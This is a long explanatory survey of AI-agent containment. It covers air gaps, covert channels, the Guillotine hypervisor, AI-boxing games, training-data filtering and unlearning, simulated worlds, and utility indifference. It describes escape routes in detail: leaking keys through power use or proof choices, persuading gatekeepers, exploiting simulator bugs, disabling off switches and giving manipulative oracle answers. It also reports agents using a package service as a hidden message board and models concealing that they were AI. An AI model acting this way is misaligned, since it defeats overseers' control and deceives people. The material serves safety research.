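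These services can also connect agents that are supposed to work separately. Two sandboxes that cannot contact each other directly can still exchange information if both can write to the same server and read what is there. A mirror stores files and folder names, and a cache may keep what an earlier agent fetched. A name server that stores recent answers might reveal to one agent what another has looked up. If all the agents use the same credential, it is also hard to tell from the server's records which agent wrote what. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents used an internal package service both to reach the internet and as what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls an "unintended message board".

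A mirror that works as intended can still undermine a task by giving the agent access to the answer. Some of the coding tasks in *Avalon-M1* asked an agent to change an older version of a public project, and the public mirror for the Go programming language would serve later versions, which might contain the answer. Copies of the project under other owners' names were also available. The researchers had to place a rule refusing requests for the project and all its copies ahead of the general rule that allowed Go packages.

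The lesson from Cowork therefore also applies to internal addresses. An allowlist entry for a package mirror gives the agent access to every function of the mirror, including those its administrators have forgotten and any that a bug exposes, so the mirror becomes part of the trusted computing base. A read-only mirror with a fixed set of packages would remove most of the danger, but it would also refuse any package nobody thought to include. OpenAI plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services its riskiest workloads can reach, and to add a second layer of network controls that doesn't depend on the sandbox. The second layer matters because it still applies when a shared service has failed.

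### The purpose of a permitted request

A good proxy can check a request's destination, account, type and contents. It has much more trouble judging whether the request serves the user's purpose, because that also depends on the task.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that limiting ChatGPT to links on a list of reputable sites is too weak, since such sites often redirect visitors elsewhere, and also too strict, since people use far more of the web than any list covers. ChatGPT instead checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of public pages that OpenAI compiled without access to anyone's conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. This check avoids the need to judge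 intentions, but it covers only data hidden in the address and gives no assurance about what the page contains.

The one egress paper in Rashidi's review went further and compared the detail in outgoing messages with what the task required. In hundreds of simulated attacks, this substantially reduced successful leaks without hurting the agents' work. But the rule depends on a person or model correctly judging what the task requires, and an allowlist was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

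Network controls can stop many attacks without identifying the purpose of a request. Blocking unapproved addresses, for example, would have kept the stolen credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise from leaving. The purpose matters when a harmful request and a useful one go to the same place. When the coding agent submits its repair of auth.ts, Anthropic's GitHub proxy can confirm that the changes are going to the right branch of the right project, but it would accept a login with a back door as well as a working one.

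## Air gaps, covert channels and human gatekeepers

An allowlist can fail to separate good requests from bad ones. An air gap removes the need for this filtering because the computer has no network connection to the outside world. On a computer with no network cable and no working radio, the malicious package could still read the developer's SSH key, and even take over the kernel, but it would have no network connection to send the key over. The trusted computing base no longer includes the proxy, the name server or the package mirror.

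An agent behind an air gap needs its model on the same side, with enough processors to run it. It also can't install packages, look up documentation or submit its work. People have to do those things for it, and whatever they carry crosses the gap.

### What still crosses an air gap

Suppose the developer brings the project's packages to the isolated computer on a USB drive and takes the repaired auth.ts away on the same drive. The malicious package comes in with the others. If the SSH key is on that computer, the package can copy it into the project's files, perhaps disguised as test data, and the key gets out when the developer publishes them. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached its isolated targets on removable drives.

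Staff can also undo an air gap by accident. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may create connections to get around technical problems, such as by plugging in a phone to download a missing file. They added that a program could vary its computation so that the hardware's radio emissions carry a message. Shielding against this exists, but its main users were military. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) noted that a system could shape its power use into a signal or hide messages in images. Such messages might reach people outside the project who don't realize that plugging something in could matter.

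### Six requirements for a container

An air gap limits whom a system can contact, which is only part of what Babcock and colleagues wanted. Their 2016 paper set six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended channels in both directions, including leftovers such as deleted files on a disk.
- It keeps logs and debugging information out of the system's control and awareness.
- The system can neither remove its tripwires nor study them in detail.
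- Researchers can rerun a test on the same inputs and get the same result.
- They can restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, so the system must never be able to rewrite firmware.
- Experiments that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, can't pass information to each other.

An air gap helps with the first requirement but does little for the rest. The paper illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to run their own code, which lets them set the score to the largest number its memory field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. An AI that found the same trick might then attack the software that reads the score to get a larger number. Without a network it couldn't contact anyone, but the researchers would still have a meaningless score and perhaps a compromised computer.

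The 2017 paper sorts containment by its cost to developers. Light containment, such as firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines, costs little. Medium containment, such as specialized hardware, adds modest costs. Heavy containment should hold even against a superintelligence. It might limit the system to a few yes-or-no answers and shuffle them before anyone reads them, so that the system can't compose a message. By this measure, most of the controls in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent products are light, and Airlock's special processors would be medium.

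Babcock and colleagues doubted that competing developers would accept heavy containment, because it would make them fall behind. But they had little confidence that light containment would hold a very capable system. Critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualization product they looked at. They saw containment as a way to test systems while researchers work on more lasting safety methods.

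### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for a model that might study its container to learn how to escape. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with its guest, and each leaves traces in shared hardware such as memory caches. The guest may be able to infer what the hypervisor has been doing by timing its own operations. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring through which the model could read the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their memory, or cut their power. It can also prevent the model from adding new executable code.

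In Guillotine, the model can't operate any device directly, not even the graphics processors that do most of its computation. It writes each request into a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor examines the request before carrying it out. Airlock handles file and network requests in a similar way, but Guillotine needs a new kind of chip.

Mickens and colleagues borrowed the idea of physical fail-safes from nuclear plants and aircraft. Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

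| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It works normally, through connections the hypervisor monitors |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or logs more of them |
| Severed | It loses all its connections, but administrators can still examine its memory |
| Offline | Every core loses power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | As above, but the cables are damaged and somebody has to replace them |
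| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

Guillotine allows network access at its standard isolation level but can create an air gap in an emergency. Any three of its seven administrators can tighten the isolation, while loosening it takes five. The hypervisor's software can also tighten it but can never loosen it. The system goes offline if either the administrators' console or the hypervisor stops receiving the regular signals they exchange. By contrast, if Claude Code's sandbox fails to start, commands run without it by default.

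Guillotine is a design, and the paper reports no working version. Its fail-safes also depend on a person or system noticing trouble in time. For this, the paper relies mostly on a "black-box misbehavior detector" that it only sketches, even though the detector is part of the trusted computing base. If the detector missed a stolen key hidden in an ordinary-looking answer, the model responsible could stay at the standard isolation level indefinitely.

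### How long a leak takes

Designers can rarely close every covert channel, so it helps to know how much damage a narrow one could do. A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can reliably carry information, usually measured in bits per second. Dividing the size of a secret by the capacity gives the shortest time in which it could leak.

Suppose the malicious package signals by switching between heavy and light computation, and an accomplice outside reads the building's power meter. If this channel carries 10 bits per second, a 256-bit key, the size used in one common type of SSH key, leaks in 25.6 seconds. A one-terabyte file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is 8 trillion bits and would take about 25,000 years.

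| Secret | At 10 bits per second | At 1,000 bits per second | At 1 billion bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 26 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Under a millionth of a second |
| Message of 1,000 characters | 13 minutes | 8 seconds | 8 millionths of a second |
| One-terabyte weight file | 25,000 years | 250 years | 2.2 hours |

The last column is the speed of a fast ordinary network connection. Bandwidth limits can therefore make stealing a model's weights impractical, even if the thief uses several covert channels at once. They do almost nothing to stop someone from stealing a password or key, or from sending a short message to an accomplice.

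Adding noise to the channel doesn't help as much as one might expect. If the accomplice misreads a random fraction *p* of the package's ten signals per second, the capacity in bits per second becomes

10 × [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)].

With a tenth of the signals wrong, the capacity falls to about 5.3 bits per second, and sending the key takes 48 seconds. With 45% wrong, barely better than guessing, sending the key still takes only about an hour. Small secrets are better kept off the machine, as Anthropic did when it moved its access tokens out of the agent's container.

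### Talking to the gatekeeper

The AI-boxing role-plays began in 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, tested the claim that no AI could talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it. He played the AI in a private online chat, and another person played the gatekeeper for at least two hours. The gatekeepers in the first two games both let him out, although they could have kept refusing and would have received $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for doing so.

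After these games, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules and said he had always kept to his side of them. The AI player could not offer real bribes or make real threats, and a release obtained by a trick didn't count. Neither player could reveal anything but the outcome. He played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. As he recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he won the first and lost the other two, bringing his total to three wins in five games. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 more games, with no time limit and against gatekeepers he had approached himself. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* gives no exact score but reports that the two men won many games, but not all.

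This is weak evidence. The secrecy rule prevents anyone else from examining the arguments that worked. There were few games, and the gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The winner of a later game reports in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again and won* knowing of no other winner besides Yudkowsky among a great many games. That overlooks Corwin, but it suggests that the famous wins may be unrepresentative. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* points out that prison guards seldom release prisoners cleverer than themselves, and doubts that Yudkowsky could talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours.

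The games also differ from real containment in ways that favor each side. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, could not consult anyone, and had sole power to open the box. A real company could change all of that. A real AI, though, could use bribes and tricks, and it might have months to try. The wins are good evidence that some people are wrong when they say nothing could persuade them, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own gatekeepers would fail.

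Newer evidence comes from actual AI systems. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, listed skill at persuasion among the risks that once seemed theoretical but were now appearing in deployed systems. The programmer Simon Willison described a covert experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which a bot invented biographical details to win arguments. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that software safeguards built into biological tools didn't stop current agents, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI. But forum users have no particular reason to be on guard, and none of this evidence establishes how often an AI could get a trained, suspicious person to break a rule.

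A company can rely less on any one person by requiring several to agree, as Guillotine does. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading each administrator independently, it would win over five of the seven only about once in 5,700 attempts. With a 50% chance for each, it would succeed 23% of the time, and with 90%, 97% of the time. Voting is therefore a strong defense against a mediocre persuader but does little to stop an excellent one. It is also weaker if the same argument works on everyone, or if the first administrators to give in help persuade the rest. Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers but left the experiment to others.

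### When the answer is the way out

Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a complicated blueprint for a molecular factory or to let the AI fetch web pages, although Yudkowsky thinks a real AI could obviously use either to get loose. Getting out this way may be easier. People build these systems because they want to act on the answers, and doing so affects the world outside the box. The developer deliberately takes the repaired auth.ts off the air-gapped computer, and it will then run on a server that handles real logins.

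One response is to ration the AI's answers. Babcock and colleagues thought that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would prevent it from persuading people to release it, but would severely reduce its usefulness. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, proposed using the most capable systems only a limited number of times. If each use carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. This suits a system that answers occasional hard questions, but not an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. If each action carried that risk, the chance of a safe run would fall to 37% after ten days. The calculation also assumes that every use is equally risky, which would be wrong if the AI behaved well until it saw a good opportunity.

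A more promising response is to ask for answers that a machine can check. Researchers could state a theorem themselves, have the AI write a formal proof, and run a small, trusted program inside the box to check every step. Nobody would have to read the AI's reasoning or be persuaded by it. If only the verdict leaves the box, the AI can send out at most one bit per theorem, however intelligent it is. It could still leak a 256-bit key over 256 theorems by deliberately failing to prove some of them. Releasing the proofs as well would let it leak much more, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the AI could encode a message in its choice of proof.

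The same method can work for some software. The developer could specify that nobody may log in without a valid password and require a proof that the new auth.ts meets this specification. That would rule out the back door that Anthropic's GitHub proxy would let through. But the proof would cover only what the developer thought to specify. If the specification didn't cover timing, the code could still reveal something about a password by taking slightly longer to reject some guesses. For much of the work people give agents, such as drafting a business plan, nobody knows how to write a specification that would exclude harmful answers.

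### Can existing safeguards hold a superintelligence?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, are more optimistic about containment than Yudkowsky. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards are feasible, and the RAND report they summarize suggests that many existing ones might be enough. They argue that even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of physics, computation and information theory, and that engineers can use those limits to slow an attack and make it easier to detect, though they don't promise a perfect defense.

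Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an AI called AIvan trying to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that AIvan might try to manipulate people instead, but consider persuasion an uncertain method that risks discovery. They recommend requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

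AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* supports their premise. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until large-scale motion becomes unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence can fully overcome this because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects to drawing practical limits from computational complexity theory, which mostly concerns methods that must solve every case of a problem. An attacker needs to solve only the case at hand and may find a shortcut. The objection is fair for most encryption, but it doesn't apply to the one-time pad, whose security doesn't depend on how hard any calculation is.

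Other critics reply that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed air gaps, and neither shielding nor encryption helps if an insider hands over the secret. Some also doubt that people can limit a superintelligence's options at all. *Option control* examines the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, locks and procedures would at best delay the superintelligence.

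RAND's argument supports keeping an AI away from a particular secret better than it supports containing an agent. AIvan is an eavesdropper, and Alice and Bob don't need anything from it. But a company wants to use its agent's work, and encryption can't make that work safe to use. A one-time pad would deliver auth.ts to the developer with its back door intact.

RAND's own research also gives reasons to act before an AI escapes. In a separate paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a RAND crisis exercise in which many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively by that stage.

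## Limiting what the agent knows about the world

Another possible way to contain an agent is to restrict its knowledge. To escape, an agent would have to know, or work out, how kernels fail, which services connect to the internet and what its monitors record, whereas the malicious package could steal a key without any such knowledge.

Developers can leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can train a model normally and then try to remove particular knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can leave the model unchanged and place the agent in a simulated world, where its actions have no real effects and it sees only what the simulation shows it.

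Most experiments on filtering and unlearning come from people worried about misuse, especially of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. These experiments measure what a model knows about biology or hacking, not whether an agent escapes a sandbox, so they provide only indirect evidence about containment.

### Leaving knowledge out

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The direct way to keep it ignorant of a subject is to delete the text about that subject before training.

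In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove documents about biology that might help somebody make a weapon. The stricter filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8 or 9% of the collection. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some of these documents in the last phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

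The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required rating each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of general ability. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

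O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for anyone who can retrain a model. They expect collecting good training text to be harder, since a fairly harmless set of such documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this failed and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering out whole documents is crude, because useful documents contain stray passages on forbidden subjects. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth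 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology and just as well in more distant subjects. After training to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training.

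The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest models in either experiment were far smaller than those used in today's leading agents.

### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the model from scratch. A widely used method, RMU, trains the finished model a little further so that text on the forbidden subject produces random internal activity while other text produces the same activity as before.

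Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They made Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, unlearn a body of material about hacking. They split the material into two parts that shared as little information as possible, then retrained the model on one part (80%) and tested it on the other (20%). If the knowledge were gone, retraining on the first part should hardly help with the second.

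| Method | Hacking score after unlearning | Hacking score after retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Two newer techniques combined | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' addition | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so RMU seemed to remove nearly all the knowledge, but retraining brought back 90% of what the model had lost. RMU also considerably damaged the model's general knowledge.

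Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and most of the variation between texts lies along a few directions in the space of those lists. Ordinary unlearning mainly shifts the model along these directions, and retraining shifts it back. In their simplified analysis, the fraction of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is roughly

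1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *T*),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Retraining that reverses 90% of the change in one direction would reverse only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method makes unlearning work mostly on the low-variance directions. With it, retraining recovered 18% of the lost score. That is a big improvement, but they concentrated on retraining and left defenses against other routes, such as prompts that coax out hidden knowledge, for future work.

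The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities a model had unlearned through RMU. Another attack on RMU, which changed no weights, brought a biology score back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

Relearning may be a problem even for models that the public can't download. A sandboxed agent usually can't retrain its own model, but companies retrain their models routinely, and an ordinary update might remove a safeguard that ten unrelated examples can undo.

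Filtering is harder to undo than unlearning in direct comparisons. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to undo token filtering as to undo RMU. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a similar gap with a method between filtering and unlearning. They reserved part of a model for biology, let articles labeled as biology change only that part, and set its weights to zero after training. In their smaller tests, unlabeled text on the target subject also mostly changed the reserved part, so deleting that part removed much of what the model had learned from the unlabeled text.

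The main model had 254 million weights and was trained on English Wikipedia. After the reserved-part method, it took 92 million tokens of retraining to regain normal performance on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 million after filtering out biology articles. Stricter filtering matched the 92 million, but only by also deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The reserved-part method slowed general learning by 6%.

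*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes another middle route, using a model that has unlearned something to train a new one from random weights. Rathi and Radford report that the new model can match one trained only on harmless data. However, training it uses much of the compute that unlearning was meant to save.

### What the agent can read or work out

Even if a model's weights contain no knowledge of a subject, an agent can still learn about it by reading. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but every defense failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

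A model can still read about things left out of its training. This gap is much bigger for an agent than for a chatbot, because most of an agent's job is reading unfamiliar files and web pages. A coding agent that never learned how a kernel flaw works may find a description of it in the documentation it opens to fix something else.

An agent can also infer what nobody has told it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists models' ability to reconstruct capabilities among the main limits on unlearning. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem while building *FutureSim*, which tests how well agents predict the news. One question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States over measles in April 2026. The official announcement naming Mexico came in January, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched the web and concluded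 that the answer had been clear since November. Canada had just lost its measles-free status then, and only the United States and Mexico were close to losing theirs. The researchers discarded the question, although hindsight may have helped GPT-5.5, which could see the announcement when it made this judgment.

Google DeepMind has argued that a model is safe if it lacks the abilities needed to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. One of those abilities is situational awareness, a model's capacity to learn and use facts about itself and its deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a badly motivated model without this ability could still do harm if its environment gave it leaked credentials or overly broad tools. The review also notes that single-session tests miss what an agent with lasting memory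 could piece together over many sessions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research on whether developers can prevent situational awareness is still at an early stage.

### An AI in a vat

A simulated world can even keep the agent from knowing whether its actions have any effect outside the simulation. If an agent in a simulated company transfers money to a stranger, researchers can learn from the transfer without anyone losing money.

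Simulating the whole world faithfully would take an infeasible amount of computation, but a simulation only has to be faithful to what the agent can observe. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far designers can simplify a simulated world without the agent being able to tell. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which a computer feeds a disembodied brain the signals it would get from an ordinary life.

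Their starting point is the agent's interface. For every sequence of actions *a* the agent might take, the interface gives the probability of every sequence of observations *y*:

p(*y*₀, …, *y*ₜ | *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ).

A world model is a set of hidden states, with rules for moving between them, that produces these probabilities. If two world models produce the same interface, no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart by acting and observing, because any experiment would have the same chance of each result in both.

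For example, suppose the coding agent can either send a test login or wait. At the real company, four servers take turns answering, and waiting doesn't change whose turn it is. Servers 1 and 3 run the repaired login code and accept the test login, while servers 2 and 4 run the old code and refuse it. The simulation replaces the servers with a script that switches between two states after each login.

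| Test login | Real company | Simulation | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Server 1 | State A | Accepted |
| Second | Server 2 | State B | Refused |
| Third | Server 3 | State A | Accepted |
| Fourth | Server 4 | State B | Refused |
| Fifth | Server 1 | State A | Accepted |

The hidden states differ, but the agent sees the same alternation however many logins it sends and however long it waits.

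Rosas and colleagues shrink a world model by merging equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if, whatever the agent does next, they give the same chances of each observation and of moving into each merged group. Servers 1 and 3 are equivalent, as are servers 2 and 4, so the company's four states become the script's two. A model is minimal when no more states can merge. States A and B can't merge because one accepts the next login and the other refuses it.

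An agent's model can have far fewer states than the world it represents. In an example from the paper, a robot either moves the top card of a 13-card deck to the bottom or shuffles the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. The deck has about 6.2 billion possible orders. Rosas and colleagues say that a model needs only about 13² states, to count the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. That seems too few, because the colors repeat in the same order after one pass through the deck, and the model has to store that order. But about 16,000 states would still be enough.

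Merging states doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues prove that designers can always reach the minimum number of states if they allow negative numbers in place of some probabilities. But the states then no longer describe situations that could occur, so researchers can't follow a simulated history through them to see what happened.

The paper also identifies the smallest model that uses only what the agent could have observed so far. It treats two past histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions for every possible course of action. This model is unique, and it marks the limit of what any agent could learn through that interface. But it may not help researchers trace a bad outcome to its cause. For that they would want a model they can run backward, and the paper proves that only some models allow this. Even the simple script involves this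 kind of trade-off, because if the agent did something alarming after a refusal, researchers couldn't tell from the script whether the trouble started at server 2 or server 4.

The guarantee also requires an exact match. If each reply included the server's name, servers 1 and 3 would no longer be equivalent and the simulation would need all four states. A coding agent with web access receives observations that depend on millions of people, and nobody can write down the probabilities for that interface. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate simulations for later work. An agent might notice where such a simulation is inexact.

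The mathematics also does not cover the computer that runs the simulation. An agent might find a bug in the simulator, as players did in Super Mario Brothers, and use it to run its own code, so a simulated world still needs a sandbox around it.

### Hiding three months of news

FutureSim relies heavily on its sandbox to limit what agents know about the world. Its agents start on a simulated December 24, 2025 and forecast the answers to 330 questions about events from January to March 2026. On each simulated day, they can search news published up to that date, revise their forecasts and move on to the next day. The models had finished training before January, so their weights didn't contain the answers.

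Everything else depended on isolating the agent's environment. Goel and colleagues ran each agent in a bubblewrap sandbox on Linux, where it could open only the folders of articles dated up to the simulated day and could connect only to the model's provider. The search tool rejected later dates. They also chose a search model that had finished training in mid-2025, so that its rankings couldn't reflect later events.

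Goel and colleagues had earlier used a live search service, Brave, and relied on its date filter to exclude later pages. On the simulated January 30, an agent searched for the favorites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a page dated January 9 that already listed the medalists from the race on February 8. The researchers replaced Brave with a frozen collection of 7.36 million articles.

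GPT-5.5 got 24.8% of the answers right when it could read new articles each day and 17.9% when the articles stopped arriving, with the same weights in both cases. A developer who wants to control what an agent knows therefore has to control its files, tools and network as well as its training. The trusted computing base then includes unusual parts, such as the dates on news articles.

FutureSim can replay real events because a forecast doesn't change them. A simulation for a coding agent would also have to generate responses to the agent's actions, because those actions affect what happens next.

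### Knowledge that useful agents need

To repair auth.ts well, the agent has to know how people break into accounts. If it doesn't know that a login's timing can leak passwords, it may write code with that flaw. It also needs to understand file permissions and network errors, or it will waste hours on a test that fails because of the sandbox.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding to illustrate the conflict, since the skills that make a model valuable to programmers could also help it attack computers. As *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out, unlearning removes knowledge regardless of context, so a security team loses the same help as an intruder.

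Filtering training data looks most promising for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and that few users need. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why filtering worked for biology, while other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke. Being offensive takes no special knowledge. An agent's habit of working around obstacles doesn't either, so filtering looks less promising for preventing it.

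Most coding agents don't need to know the biology used to make weapons. Filtering it out would reduce the harm an agent could do if it escaped or an attacker took control of it. The knowledge an agent would use to escape is a worse candidate for filtering, because much of it is ordinary programming and system administration that coding agents need.

As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their weights private could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a database that the model can access only when working for trusted users. Those users would still benefit from the knowledge, but keeping it from everyone else would depend on the database's access rules as well as on the knowledge being absent from the model.

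## Removing the agent's incentive to leave

A coding agent needs much of the knowledge that would help it escape. Some researchers propose changing the agent's incentives instead of restricting its knowledge, so that it can know all about the outside world and still have no reason to affect it. Most of these designs are theoretical and were developed for hypothetical AIs far more capable than people. Researchers have tested only a few of the ideas on real models.

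### Indifference to an off switch

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI that nobody fully trusts and a guard ready to blow it up at the first hint of betrayal. An AI that planned to betray people would first try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. Because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, an AI that then decided to rebel would probably not bother to disarm them, and the guard could still destroy it.

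The method assumes that the AI has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and that it chooses the actions with the highest expected number. The designers pick a chance event *X*, such as a quantum measurement, and arrange for the explosives to go off almost certainly if *X* = 1. They then correct the utility of every outcome in which *X* = 1:

corrected utility = original utility − *U*(*X* = 1) + *U*(*X* = 0).

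Here *U*(*X* = 1) and *U*(*X* = 0) are the AI's expected utilities after each result, given everything that happened beforehand. The correction makes them equal, and Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event then don't depend on how likely *X* = 1 is.

Suppose that finishing the login repair is worth 10 to the coding agent, a shutdown halfway through is worth 2, and each has a 50% chance. Disabling the off switch guarantees that the agent will finish, but the effort subtracts 1. Leaving the switch alone is worth 6 on average and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it. The correction adds 8 to the shutdown outcome. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

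Changing the utility function leaves the AI's beliefs accurate. The AI only acts as though a shutdown could never happen, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call "effective disbelief". Designers might get similar behavior by making the AI believe that a shutdown will never happen, but an early post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, warns that a superintelligence could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why, and might then change them back.

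An agent that doesn't care about its off switch also has no reason to keep it working. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of indifference, in which shutting down gives the AI whatever it would expect to receive once it has reached the shutdown button. The AI may still gain by never reaching the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which indifference makes an AI shut down on instruction. For example, people have to stay vigilant and be able to shut down any other agents the AI creates, and the AI must lose nothing by being cautious. Even then the guarantee is weak, because it holds only if the AI can still obey when the instruction comes, whatever it did earlier.

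Armstrong doubted that people could sort all possible worlds into the groups that the correction requires, and thought it dangerous to leave the job to the AI. An AI that redesigned itself might also lose its indifference. Designers of today's agents would face an earlier obstacle, since nobody knows how to find a utility function inside a language model and edit it.

### An oracle that expects no readers

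Indifference looks more practical for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the worst-case assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it.

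After the oracle has chosen its answer, there is a small chance of an "erasure", event *E*. If *E* happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automated system waits to find out what really happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If *E* doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is therefore

*R′* = *I* × *R*,

where *R* is the score for accuracy and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

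Suppose an investor asks the oracle to name a company whose shares will rise by 10% this month, and *E* has probability 0.01. The oracle could name an obscure company whose shares will certainly rise that much if investors read the prediction and rush to buy, but have only a 0.3 chance of doing so otherwise. Or it could honestly name a large company whose shares have a 0.8 chance of rising that much either way.

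| | Manipulative answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right if people read it | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chance of being right if nobody reads it | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward for an ordinary oracle | 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.993 | 0.8 |
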